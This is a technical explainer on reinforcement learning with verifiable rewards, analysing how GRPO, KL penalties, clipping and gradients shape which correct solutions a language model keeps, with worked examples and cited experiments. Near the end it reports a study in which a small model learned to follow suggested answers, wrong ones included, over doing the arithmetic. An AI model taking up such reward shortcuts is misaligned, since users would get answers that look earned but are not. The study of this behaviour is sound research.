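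*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL loses little diversity, but its main measure is pass@k, which for a single prompt is a function of p. Averaged over many prompts, pass@k also depends on how the pass rates are spread. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest has an average pass rate of 50% and a pass@8 of 50%. One that solves every prompt half the time has the same average pass rate but a pass@8 of 99.6%. In the paper's runs, GRPO pushed pass rates toward 0 and 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out. This is an advantage for repeated sampling, but pass@k doesn't measure whether a model has one solution to a prompt or several.

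### Where the argument stops

The choice of function matters when there are several prompts and the model can't solve them all perfectly. Suppose a model could reach pass rates of 95% and 15% on two prompts, or 50% on both. Averaged over the two prompts, the pass rate and GRPO's arcsine function are higher for the first option, while log p is higher for the second. Since the prompts share the model's parameters, the choice of function could also change which solutions the model uses. Davis and Recht say such effects are hard to predict and see no reason to prefer any function over the plain pass rate.

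The argument also assumes that each reward is exactly 0 or 1 and doesn't depend on the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a diversity bonus that breaks this condition. With that bonus, dividing by the standard deviation changes where training settles. In one case, the best answer ends up with 68.6% of the probability instead of 87.5%. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended close to the lower figure, at 69.5%.

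*Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that even with exact 0/1 marks, two responses with the same mark may not be equally correct. If C were an incorrect response that the verifier marked 1, "always C" would still be an optimum.

The arcsine result leaves out another feature of the original GRPO, which averages each response's loss over its own tokens. Liu and colleagues show that this favors shorter correct responses. Each token in a 100-token solution gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token solution with the same reward. Dr. GRPO removes both this division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by length doesn't change which policies are optimal, since a group of all-correct responses still produces no update, but it can affect which optimal policy training approaches.

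Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that the policy can take any distribution. A language model can only approach a pass rate of 1, so small differences in the remaining error decide which policy scores higher. Dymetman adds that a limited model may be able to represent "always C" but not the 50/30/20 split. In that case, the model can't reach all of the tied policies.

### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

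A developer who wants a preference among correct responses, but no reference model, can add an entropy bonus. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is largest when all responses are equally likely. The objective becomes E[v(y)] + αH(π), where α sets the strength of the bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows that, for any reward r(y), the optimal probability of a response is proportional to exp(r(y)/α). With a 0/1 mark, every correct response has weight exp(1/α) and every wrong one has weight 1.

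The optimum therefore spreads its correct probability evenly, whatever the reference's proportions were. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the relation to the KL penalty clear:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that favors texts that are likely under the reference. A plain entropy bonus leaves out that term, so a correct solution that the reference almost never generates gets as much probability as any other correct solution.

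The KL penalty also kept the policy away from nonsense. Fu and colleagues calculate the share of wrong responses at the entropy-bonus optimum as N/(N + S·exp(1/α)), where N is the number of wrong texts and S is the number of correct ones. In the example, with three correct answers and one wrong one, the share at α = 0.1 is about 0.0015%. If the wrong answer is split into a million different wrong texts, the share rises to 94%. The KL optimum at β = 0.1 would stay at 0.02% wrong, because the reference's total probability on wrong texts would still be 0.80.

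The problem grows with length. Suppose that half of the possible tokens at each position keep a response correct. Wrong 500-token responses then outnumber correct ones by about 2^500 to 1, and the optimal policy gives most of its probability to wrong responses unless α is below about 0.003. Training may stop well short of this optimum, so the calculation doesn't predict what a short run with a small α will produce.

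As α shrinks toward zero, the probability of wrong responses goes to zero and the optimum approaches equal thirds, while as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches 50/30/20. Both limits belong to the tied set, and both objectives become the plain pass rate when their coefficient is exactly zero. Training with no penalty therefore can't be treated as training with a very weak one, because the answer would depend on which term we shrink.

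Fu and colleagues propose counting entropy only over correct responses. When the entropy coefficient is above 0 and at most 1, the unique optimum gives every correct response the same probability and every wrong response zero, though they note that GRPO with clipping is not guaranteed to reach it. Solutions can still differ in probability, because some can be worded in more ways than others. If the verifier accepted 1,000 wordings of A and only 10 of C, that optimum would make A 100 times as likely as C.

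## Which of the equally rewarded policies does training reach?

The objective gives every always-correct policy the same value, so the update rule determines which one training approaches. Starting from the same policy, two standard rules both raise the pass rate but end at different policies. The natural policy gradient ends at the conditioned reference. The ordinary policy gradient, in its simplest setting, ends up putting all the probability on the correct response that was most likely at the start.

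Both results assume that training can adjust the probability of each whole response separately, takes very small steps, and uses exact averages instead of estimates from samples.

### The natural policy gradient keeps the weights

Gradient methods look for the small change that raises the pass rate most, and these two rules measure the size of a change differently. The ordinary gradient measures it in the model's parameters. The natural gradient measures it in the policy's probabilities, by the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step. For a single prompt, the natural gradient gives

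d log π(y)/dt = v(y) − p,

where t is training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) and p is the current pass rate. Every correct response grows at the rate 1 − p, and every wrong one shrinks at the rate p. At the start of the running example p is 0.20, so A, B and C all grow at a rate of 0.8, and A stays 1.67 times as likely as B.

Solving the equation gives

π_t(y) = π_0(y) exp(t·v(y)) / Z_t,

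where π_0 is the starting policy and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, with 1/t in place of β. Training without a penalty until t = 2 therefore gives the same policy as the optimum at β = 0.5, with a pass rate of 65%. Training until t = 10 gives the optimum at β = 0.1. As training continues, the policy approaches the 50/30/20 split, although no term in the objective favors it.

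Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for a much wider class of problems, in which an agent takes a series of actions and later rewards count for less. After training for time t, the policy maximizes the reward minus 1/t times its divergence from the starting policy. As t grows, the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. The divergence is the KL at each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. With one prompt, and a whole response counted as one action, it reduces to KL(π‖π_ref), and the closest optimal policy is the conditioned reference.

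The starting policy thus acts as a reference even though the trainer keeps no copy of it. For this update rule, training without a KL penalty reaches the same policy as training with one in the limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

The theorem assumes exact gradients. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a version that learns from samples and uses a second component to estimate how good each action is. They start with equal probabilities for all actions, so the closest optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over the optimal actions. With high probability, the KL divergence from that even policy to the trained one stays below a fixed bound throughout training. This prevents the probability of any optimal action from falling to zero, though these probabilities may become quite unequal. For t policy updates,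 the guarantee requires a number of samples per update that grows roughly as t².

Computing the exact natural gradient requires a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. This is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so language-model training starts from the ordinary gradient instead.

### The ordinary gradient widens the lead

Give each response i an adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and let its probability be

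π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j).

The ordinary gradient of the pass rate changes the logits at the rate

dθ_i/dt = π_i (v_i − p).

The natural gradient has no factor π_i in front. With that factor, a correct response that is already likely gets a larger push. For two correct responses i and j, the logarithm of their ratio is θ_i − θ_j, so

d log(π_i/π_j)/dt = (π_i − π_j)(1 − p).

The right-hand side is positive whenever i is ahead and the policy still makes some errors. At the start of the example, the log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate of (0.10 − 0.06) × 0.8 = 0.032. It keeps growing throughout training because the pass rate has no term that restores the original ratio.

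A conserved quantity gives the whole path. For a correct response, dθ_i/dt = π_i(1 − p), and π_i is exp(θ_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. By the chain rule,

d exp(−θ_i)/dt = −exp(−θ_i) π_i (1 − p) = −(1 − p) / Σ exp(θ_j).

The index i has dropped out of the right-hand side. So exp(−θ_i) falls by the same amount for every correct response, and the differences between these quantities never change. Call the total fall so far s. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its response's probability, the weight exp(θ_i) of a correct response becomes

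w_i = 1 / (1/π_i(0) − s).

For A, B and C this gives 1/(10 − s), 1/(16.67 − s) and 1/(25 − s). The wrong answer's weight follows from another constant. The rates dθ_i/dt add up to p − p = 0, so the sum of the logits doesn't change, and neither does the product of the four weights. It stays at 0.10 × 0.06 × 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.000192. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probabilities:

| s | A | B | C | Wrong | Pass rate | Split of the correct probability (%) |
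|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.800 | 20% | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 5 | 0.357 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.400 | 60% | 60 / 26 / 15 |
| 9 | 0.822 | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 98% | 84 / 11 / 5 |
| 9.9 | 0.979 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 98 / 1.4 / 0.6 |

These figures were calculated for the running example, not taken from a published experiment. At the same 99.98% pass rate, training with the natural gradient would still give a 50/30/20 split.

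As s approaches 10, A's weight grows without limit, while B's approaches 0.15 and C's approaches 0.067. B and C therefore end with higher logits than they started with, and they lose probability only because A's logit keeps growing. B's probability rises from 6% to about 17.5%, when the pass rate is near 81%, and then falls. A developer who stopped at a 60% pass rate would find all three correct answers more common than before, and might not notice that A's lead over B and C had started to grow.

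Training slows as the pass rate p nears 100%, because the factor 1 − p shrinks. Going from 98% to 99.98% takes more than 60 times as much training as reaching 98% did. For one prompt, the rescaling in Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL changes the speed but not the path, so on average, without clipping, all three pass through the rows of the table. Large-group GRPO gives extra weight to pass rates near 100%, so it goes from 98% to 99.98% faster than Dr. GRPO.

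The path depends on how many wrong responses there are. If the wrong answer is split into a million equally likely wrong texts, the correct answers reach an 84/11/5 split when the pass rate is only 60%. The ordinary gradient lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its probability, so it barely lowers the logits of a million very unlikely texts. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from raising the correct logits, and A's rises the most. The natural gradient would keep the 50/30/20 split in this case too.

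### Solutions missing from the sample

In practice, training uses only a group of sampled responses. In the running example, 72% of groups of eight drawn from the reference policy contain no C. In those groups, GRPO gives C no direct reinforcement, even though C is correct.

Suppose the group contains two copies of A and six wrong answers. GRPO's standardized rewards sum to zero, so the update raises A's logit, lowers the wrong answer's logit by the same amount, and leaves B's and C's logits unchanged. C's probability still rises a little, because the wrong answer loses more probability than A gains, but C falls further behind A. Later in training, once A is more likely than the wrong answer, the same kind of update lowers C's probability.

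Sampling can also put one correct response ahead of another that started with the same probability. The averaged equation keeps the two equal, but in practice one will turn up more often in some early group, move slightly ahead, and then gain from the factor (π_i − π_j)(1 − p) in every later step. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes similar dynamics and reports that a uniform start collapsed onto one arbitrary response. Under the natural gradient, a chance lead would neither grow nor shrink on average. But estimating that gradient from samples means pushing each sampled correct response in inverse proportion to its probability. The push would be 2.5 times as large for C as for A, and very large for a very rare solution on the few occasions when it appeared.

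A softmax policy never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so a lost solution could in principle come back, but it has few chances to do so. The largest MaxRL runs sample roughly 80 responses per prompt, so a solution with a probability of one in a thousand has less than an 8% chance of appearing even once.

### What Dang and colleagues prove

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyze this setting with sampling included. Their policy chooses among K correct responses and one wrong one, each with its own logit. They study a simplified GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which samples a response and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, the policy converges with probability 1 to a single correct response.

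The published proof has a gap. Let u be the amount by which the leader's logit lead over a rival grows in one step. The proof requires the average of exp(−u) to be below 1, but it shows only that the average of exp(u) is above 1. Random fluctuations can push both averages above 1 at once.

For GRPO, the drift calculated earlier still supports the conclusion that one correct response wins permanently. Each group that mixes correct and wrong responses widens the leading response's lead on average, although such groups become rare as the pass rate approaches 100%. The case for REINFORCE is weaker. Once the wrong response has almost vanished, nearly every sample earns a reward of 1 and the average drift is close to zero, so the gap between two correct responses wanders at random. The gap should be very large most of the time, so one response should usually dominate, but which one leads can still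 change.

A second theorem covers training with a KL penalty toward the starting policy. If REINFORCE converges in this setting, the correct responses keep the relative probabilities they had at the start, which matches the earlier result for the optimum at any β above zero. Dang and colleagues conclude that training with the penalty cannot make the correct responses more diverse than they were at the start, so a diverse starting policy matters.

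The theorem assumes that training converges. With a fixed step size, however, each sampled response moves the logits noticeably, so a policy that still produces several responses never settles completely. The theorem describes the point where the average update is zero. How closely training stays near that point depends on the step size and the strength of the penalty's pull, which is proportional to β.

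### Rewarding correct responses and punishing wrong ones

Policy gradients can raise the pass rate by making sampled correct responses more likely or by making sampled wrong ones less likely. For one prompt, both approaches give the same update on average, because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response add up to one, so their gradients are equal and opposite.

Individual steps look very different. The table shows how one sampled response changes the log-ratio of A to B under the reference policy, with learning rate η and no baseline.

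| Sampled response | Probability | Rewarding correct responses only | Punishing wrong responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +0.96η | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | −1.04η | 0 |
| C | 0.04 | −0.04η | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0 | +0.04η |
| Average | | +0.032η | +0.032η |

Rewarding correct responses moves the ratio in large jumps whose direction depends on which response was sampled, while punishing wrong responses moves it in small steps that always favor whichever response is already ahead. The average change is the same, but rewarding correct responses adds far more noise, and that noise produces arbitrary leads.

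Once every sampled response to a prompt is correct, punishment stops because there are no wrong responses. GRPO also stops, because a group of all-correct responses produces no update. Reward without a baseline continues to reinforce whichever correct response it samples, so the random drift continues.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight responses per prompt. They updated the model on only its correct responses, only its wrong ones, or both. A weighted version used both but multiplied the reward for correct responses by 0.1. The table gives pass rates in percent.

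| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 43.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong responses gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO and kept all of the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training only on correct responses lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points. The AIME column is much less reliable because AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is only three problems.

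The model's entropy followed the same order. It fell quickly in training on correct responses only, stayed near the base model's level in training on wrong responses only, and fell gradually under PPO and GRPO. On a second model, Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off, correct-only training did not improve on the base model. Wrong-only training raised the model's pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on.

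If the average gradients are equal, something outside the one-prompt average must account for such a large gap between the methods. The noise and the continued updates on solved prompts are likely causes. Zhu and colleagues also split each batch into smaller ones and updated the model after each, so most updates used responses from a slightly older policy. The exact cancellation then fails, and repeated updates toward the same few correct responses can add up. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

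Their explanation is that punishing a wrong token passes its probability to the alternatives in line with the probabilities the model already gave them. Their equations raise each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, which favors the more probable alternatives but doesn't preserve their relative weights. Keeping the ratios would require raising all the alternatives' logits by the same amount. A proportional increase widens the most probable alternative's lead, by 0.04η in the example.

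Nor do these results measure relative weights, since a model could keep its pass@256 while settling on one solution to each problem it solves.

### What clipping does to the ratios

With the common clipping margin of 0.2, the limit is a 20% rise in probability for a token from a correct response and a 20% fall for a token from a wrong one. No probability has moved yet on the first update after sampling, so clipping matters only when training reuses a batch.

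The upper clipping limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. A token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so training can keep raising it. When both tokens lead to correct responses, clipping limits only the rare one's gains, which adds to the common one's advantage. *DAPO* loosens the upper limit, which works against this effect.

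The lower limit tends to do the opposite, because it stops training from suppressing the tokens of wrong responses too far in one batch, and some of those tokens may also be useful in correct responses.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests both tendencies. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, so changes in entropy could not come from learning to solve the problems. Another trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with true rewards. In both, averaged over three runs, clipping at the lower limit raised entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduced it. This is only indirect evidence about correct responses, because entropy also reflects the variety among wrong ones.

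When an update covers many tokens, clipping can change its direction and the ratios between responses, because it removes some tokens' contributions and keeps others. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping does not substantially change their analysis because it limits the size of an update without changing its direction, but that is true in general only for a single token.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines which rare tokens GRPO loses. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often open a new line of reasoning, and over training the model stopped sampling them in places where it gave them a low probability. An entropy bonus made performance collapse sooner. It also brought back irrelevant words such as "cost", much as we would expect from the earlier calculation about nonsense texts.

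Their remedy removes the lower clipping limit, which should speed up the loss, according to the entropy results. But it also adds a KL term that protects plausible rare tokens when they occur in wrong responses. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the lower limit alone. In their runs that used each batch for a single update, clipping could not have had any effect.

### From whole responses to tokens

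A language model has no separate logit for each response. It chooses one token at a time, and the result for the natural gradient survives this change if training can adjust the next-token probabilities after every prefix separately. Let V be the probability that a response beginning with a given prefix ends up correct. The natural gradient changes the log-probability of each next token at the rate

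V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix without it).

Adding these rates along a complete response cancels the intermediate values and leaves v(y) − p, the response's mark minus the pass rate before the first token, as before. Correct responses therefore still keep their relative weights.

With the ordinary gradient, the outcome depends on which responses share tokens. Suppose B and C begin with the same token, while A and the wrong answer each begin with their own. The two openings that lead to correct answers each have a probability of 0.10, so training raises both equally. After the opening shared by B and C, every continuation is correct, so the gradient there is zero and B stays 1.5 times as likely as C. Training ends at 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, which happens to be the conditioned reference.

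Now suppose that A and B share the opening token instead. Their opening has a probability of 0.16, against 0.04 for C's, and training ends with 62.5% on A, 37.5% on B and nothing on C. The reference probabilities, the objective and the update rule are the same in both cases. The tie between the openings in the first case is fragile, however, because sampling could favor either one by chance.

In long responses, leads build up at tokens that many texts share, such as an early choice between algebra and geometry. Any particular 500-token text is so improbable that the model will hardly ever sample it twice, and the difference π_i − π_j between two such texts is practically zero. If one early choice succeeds more often than the other, their average rewards differ and the calculation changes.

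A real network also uses the same parameters for all prefixes and prompts. Reinforcing one solution can raise or lower the probability of similar solutions that were missing from the group, and training on one problem changes the answers to others. The conserved quantity is no longer constant, so the percentages in the worked example don't predict what a trained model will show. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the step for each parameter, so real training follows neither of the two gradients exactly. The basic asymmetry can still persist, because a policy learns from what it samples and samples its likely solutions more often.

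Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small autoregressive transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a random graph of 100 nodes, where many pairs have several valid paths. They first trained the model on ten random paths for each training pair, then applied a policy gradient that rewarded any valid path. The variety of the model's paths fell during this second stage and kept falling after accuracy on the training pairs had reached 100%.

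At perfect accuracy, an exact gradient of the pass rate would be zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for valid paths, 0 for invalid ones and no KL term, each policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the valid paths the model has just sampled. A model that always succeeds therefore still imitates a random sample of its own answers at each step, which is the drift that REINFORCE shows once every response is correct. GRPO would make no update on such groups, so variety should not decline further on the same prompts after the model reaches perfect accuracy. Adding a KL term preserved some of the variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

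## What happens when some ways of solving a problem succeed more often?

Any two correct responses earn the same reward, but two strategies rarely have the same average reward. A strategy is a way of attempting a problem, such as using coordinates or looking for similar triangles, and its average reward is its success rate. A model usually makes more mistakes with one strategy than with another, so its pass rate is higher when it picks the more reliable strategy more often.

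### Choosing between 90% and 80%

Suppose the reference model tries a geometry problem with coordinates half the time and with similar triangles the other half. It succeeds on 90% of its attempts with coordinates and 80% with triangles, for a pass rate of 85%. Suppose also that training can change how often the model picks each method, but not how often each one succeeds.

If the model picks coordinates with probability q, its pass rate is 0.8 + 0.1q. Without a KL penalty, the only optimum is q = 1, where the model never uses triangles and its pass rate is 90%.

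The conditioned reference would keep both methods. Correct solutions with coordinates make up 45% of the reference's responses and correct solutions with triangles make up 40%, so the odds are 1.125 to 1 in favor of coordinates. But to match the conditioned reference, a policy would have to eliminate the mistakes in both methods, which training can't do here.

With a KL penalty, the optimum has the same form as before, except that each method's success rate replaces the 0/1 mark. The optimum multiplies the reference's odds of picking coordinates by exp(0.10/β).

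| β | Odds of picking coordinates over triangles | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 87.3% |
| 0.04 | 12 | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | exp(100), about 3 × 10^43 | 90.0% |

If training could change the probability of every response separately, the odds among correct responses would be 1.125 at every β above zero. When it can change only the choice of method, the penalty at β = 0.001 is too small to keep triangles in use. Dropping a method that the reference uses half the time adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of divergence. This lowers the objective by 0.0007, while the higher pass rate raises it by 0.05.

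A small penalty therefore preserves the starting odds between two strategies only when their success rates are equal or extremely close. If the strategies start out equally likely, the odds stay below 2 to 1 only if their success rates differ by less than 0.69β. That is 35 percentage points at β = 0.5, 2.8 points at β = 0.04 and 0.07 points at β = 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the odds even more uneven. At β = 0.04, it would raise the odds in the example from 12 to about 4,000.

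### When execution improves too

The result changes if training also makes the model better at each method. With the natural gradient and separately adjustable probabilities, the odds of picking coordinates rise only from 1 to 1.125, because they grow at a rate equal to the gap in success rates, which closes as both methods approach 100%. The policy ends at the conditioned reference, as before.

With the ordinary gradient, a method improves faster the more often the model uses it. If the model picks a method with probability q and succeeds with it at rate a, the method's log-odds of success rise in proportion to q × a(1 − a). At the start, this product is 0.080 for triangles and 0.045 for coordinates, so triangles, the weaker method, improves faster. But if the model picked triangles only 10% of the time, the figures would be 0.016 and 0.081, and triangles would fall further behind. Training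 could therefore drop a method that would have become the better one if the model had used it more.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for treating execution as fixed. In the training runs it analyzed, the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed relatively stable. Training mostly changed a small set of critical tokens, which changed how often the model used each pattern. Slow improvement in execution could still matter over a long training run.

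### The strategy-collapse theory

Accuracy in long RLVR runs sometimes rises for a while and then falls sharply. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, attribute this to the loss of strategies. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied rare tokens.)

Strategies are defined here by how training on one response affects others. Let U_i be the gradient of response i's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. A small update that reinforces response j changes the log-probability of response i in proportion to K_ij = U_i · U_j. Two responses are similar if K_ij is positive and their K values with every other sampled response are nearly the same. Similarity isn't transitive, so two responses belong to the same strategy only if they are similar to exactly the same set of responses.

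The definition doesn't depend on meaning or correctness, so one strategy can contain both right and wrong responses. To compare these strategies with ordinary solution methods, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by method. Pairs of answers that used the same method had much larger positive K values than pairs that used different methods.

Their main theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. They claim that, with high probability, all three put nearly all of the model's probability for a problem on a single strategy in fewer training steps than a response has tokens. The theorem assumes fresh responses at every step and an accuracy that never reaches 0 or 1. It also assumes a learning rate far below 1/L and far above 1/L³, where L is the response length in tokens. For 1,000-token responses,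 those bounds are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹.

In the proof, each strategy's share grows in proportion to its fitness, which measures how much updates on the whole training set raise or lower that share. Fitness therefore depends on more than the success rate on one problem. A correct but specialized method can lose probability because training on other problems favors a more general one, such as brute-force calculation. The proof assumes that the K values, the advantages (each response's reward relative to the average) and the mix of responses within each strategy stay constant, so only the strategies' shares change.

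The proof treats advantages as constant except for changes caused by clipping. This is doubtful because a correct response's advantage is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the pass rate rises from 20% to 80%. The proof also assumes that, because there are so many responses, any response to one problem has nearly the same gradient as some response to another. In a model with billions of parameters, a large number of responses doesn't guarantee such a match. We would still expect concentration when success rates differ and stay fixed, but the theorem doesn't reliably establish how fast it happens in real training.

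A second theorem is meant to explain why concentration would lower accuracy. It gives a minimum number of usable strategies, which grows with the accuracy, the number of test problems and m, the smallest number of strategies that any problem had before training. But a model can be accurate with only one strategy per problem, as the always-A policy in the running example shows. The theorem can't rule out such a policy later in training, because it covers only an early stretch that starts from a policy still using all its strategies.

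The test of this bound was also lenient, because a small m makes the bound easier to satisfy. Huang and colleagues set m to 4, the smallest number of methods that DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed for any of 1,000 problems. All the models they tested, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfied the bound. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to GPQA, whose questions have only four options, so concentration doesn't necessarily lower accuracy there.

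Their third theorem generalizes the exp(0.10/β) result. If the reward gap between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best one, whether the penalty is KL or the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. With a KL penalty and two strategies that are equally likely under the reference model, a 99% share requires a gap of 4.6β, which is 18 percentage points at β = 0.04 and less than half a point at β = 0.001. The theorem assumes that each strategy's reward stays fixed, so it doesn't apply if training closes the gap.

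### The experiments and the remedy

Huang and colleagues observed sudden drops in accuracy in Qwen and Phi models under GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GRPO with a KL or JS penalty. They also prompted the models for particular approaches and found that distinct strategies had become harder to elicit.

They use an index of how similar the responses in a group are as a warning signal. It is the squared length of the sum of the responses' logit gradients, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. During GRPO training it crossed their threshold of 1.013 early, then surged before accuracy fell. The index would also be high if the model had begun to repeat the same bad text, so the surge doesn't show that accuracy fell because the model lost strategies.

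Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four strategy suggestions for each problem, without calculations or answers, and the model then samples a separate group of responses for each suggestion. During training, a regularizer measures how much the average log-probability of each strategy's correct responses has risen relative to the model before RLVR. It lowers the probability of the strategies that have risen most and raises the probability of those that lag behind.

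The regularizer has no effect if the probabilities of all four correct strategies have risen by the same factor, so it favors the reference model's ratios between them rather than equal shares. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't penalize this shared increase, so it can preserve those ratios without directly limiting the pass rate.

The table gives accuracy on Qwen3-4B in percent, averaged over four attempts per problem.

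| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 21.6 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| DAPO | 43.3 | 40.8 | 84.3 | 44.5 |
| GRPO with suggestions only | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

Mesh Learning also beat the best alternative on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.6 to 3.4 points, and did better than GRPO and DAPO on Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The suggestions alone gave little or no benefit, which is evidence that the regularizer produced the gains, although the main results include no run with the regularizer alone. The gap on AIME 2026 is about four of 30 problems. The scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show how the probability is divided among correct solutions.

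### Length and format as tie-breakers

Other parts of a training recipe can favor one correct response over another. GRPO's division by response length favors the shorter one. Suppose that in the running example B takes half as many tokens as each of A, C and the wrong answer. Without the division, the gradient would initially raise A's logit at a rate of 0.080 and B's at 0.048. The division doubles B's weight relative to the others, and the rates become 0.075 for A and 0.093 for B. B overtakes A and eventually takes nearly all the probability, even though A was more common in the reference.

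Liu and colleagues point out that the same division spreads the penalty for a long wrong response over more tokens, so each token is penalized less. This can favor one of two equally successful strategies. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time with 500-token solutions, but one's failures take 500 tokens and the other's take 2,000. At a pass rate of 80%, correct responses have an advantage of 0.2 and wrong ones −0.8. For the strategy with short failures, the rewards and penalties cancel on average. For the one with long failures, the penalty per token is only a quarter as strong, so training makes the model use that strategy more often.

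Liu and colleagues suspect that this bias explains part of the growth in response length during R1-Zero-like training, which others had taken as a sign of improving reasoning. They also found division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. A developer can therefore introduce this tie-breaker unintentionally.

A penalty for overlong responses changes the reward itself. With β = 0, any correct response under the limit scores higher than any correct response over it, however rare the shorter response was in the reference model. The penalty can reverse which of two strategies has the higher average reward. If half the attempts with coordinates ran over the limit and each lost 0.25, the average reward for coordinates would fall from 0.90 to 0.775, below the 0.80 for triangles. A hard cutoff can have the same effect without an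 explicit penalty, because a response that is cut off before its final answer gets a reward of 0.

When two strategies reach the correct answer equally often, a format reward favors the one that follows the required format more often. Once the model follows the format reliably with every strategy, they all earn the same format reward, and it no longer affects the choice. Early in training, the format can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when they gave it only the question, and 0.0% with the R1 template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The drop may reflect worse reasoning as well as answers that the grader couldn't read.

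### Traits that the verifier doesn't check

Training can also change traits that appear nowhere in the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(y) be the amount of a trait in response y, T its average over the policy, and ω(y) the response's new probability divided by its old one. If the score depends only on the prompt and the response, one update changes the average by

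ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

A trait becomes more common when responses that have it gain probability, whatever the reason. For a small natural-gradient step of size η, ω is about 1 + η(v − p), so the trait's frequency changes only if the trait correlates with the verifier's mark. The ordinary gradient can also spread an uncorrelated trait. Suppose that A uses a diagram, B and C don't, and half of the wrong responses do. Half of the correct responses then use one too, so diagrams don't correlate with the mark. But the ordinary gradient widens A's lead over B and C until nearly every response includes a diagram.

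Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

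Following the hint and doing the arithmetic both count as strategies here. A model this small may have made so many arithmetic mistakes that following the hint was more reliable at first. Perfect arithmetic would have earned the full reward in every run, but training favored following the hint, which needed less practice.

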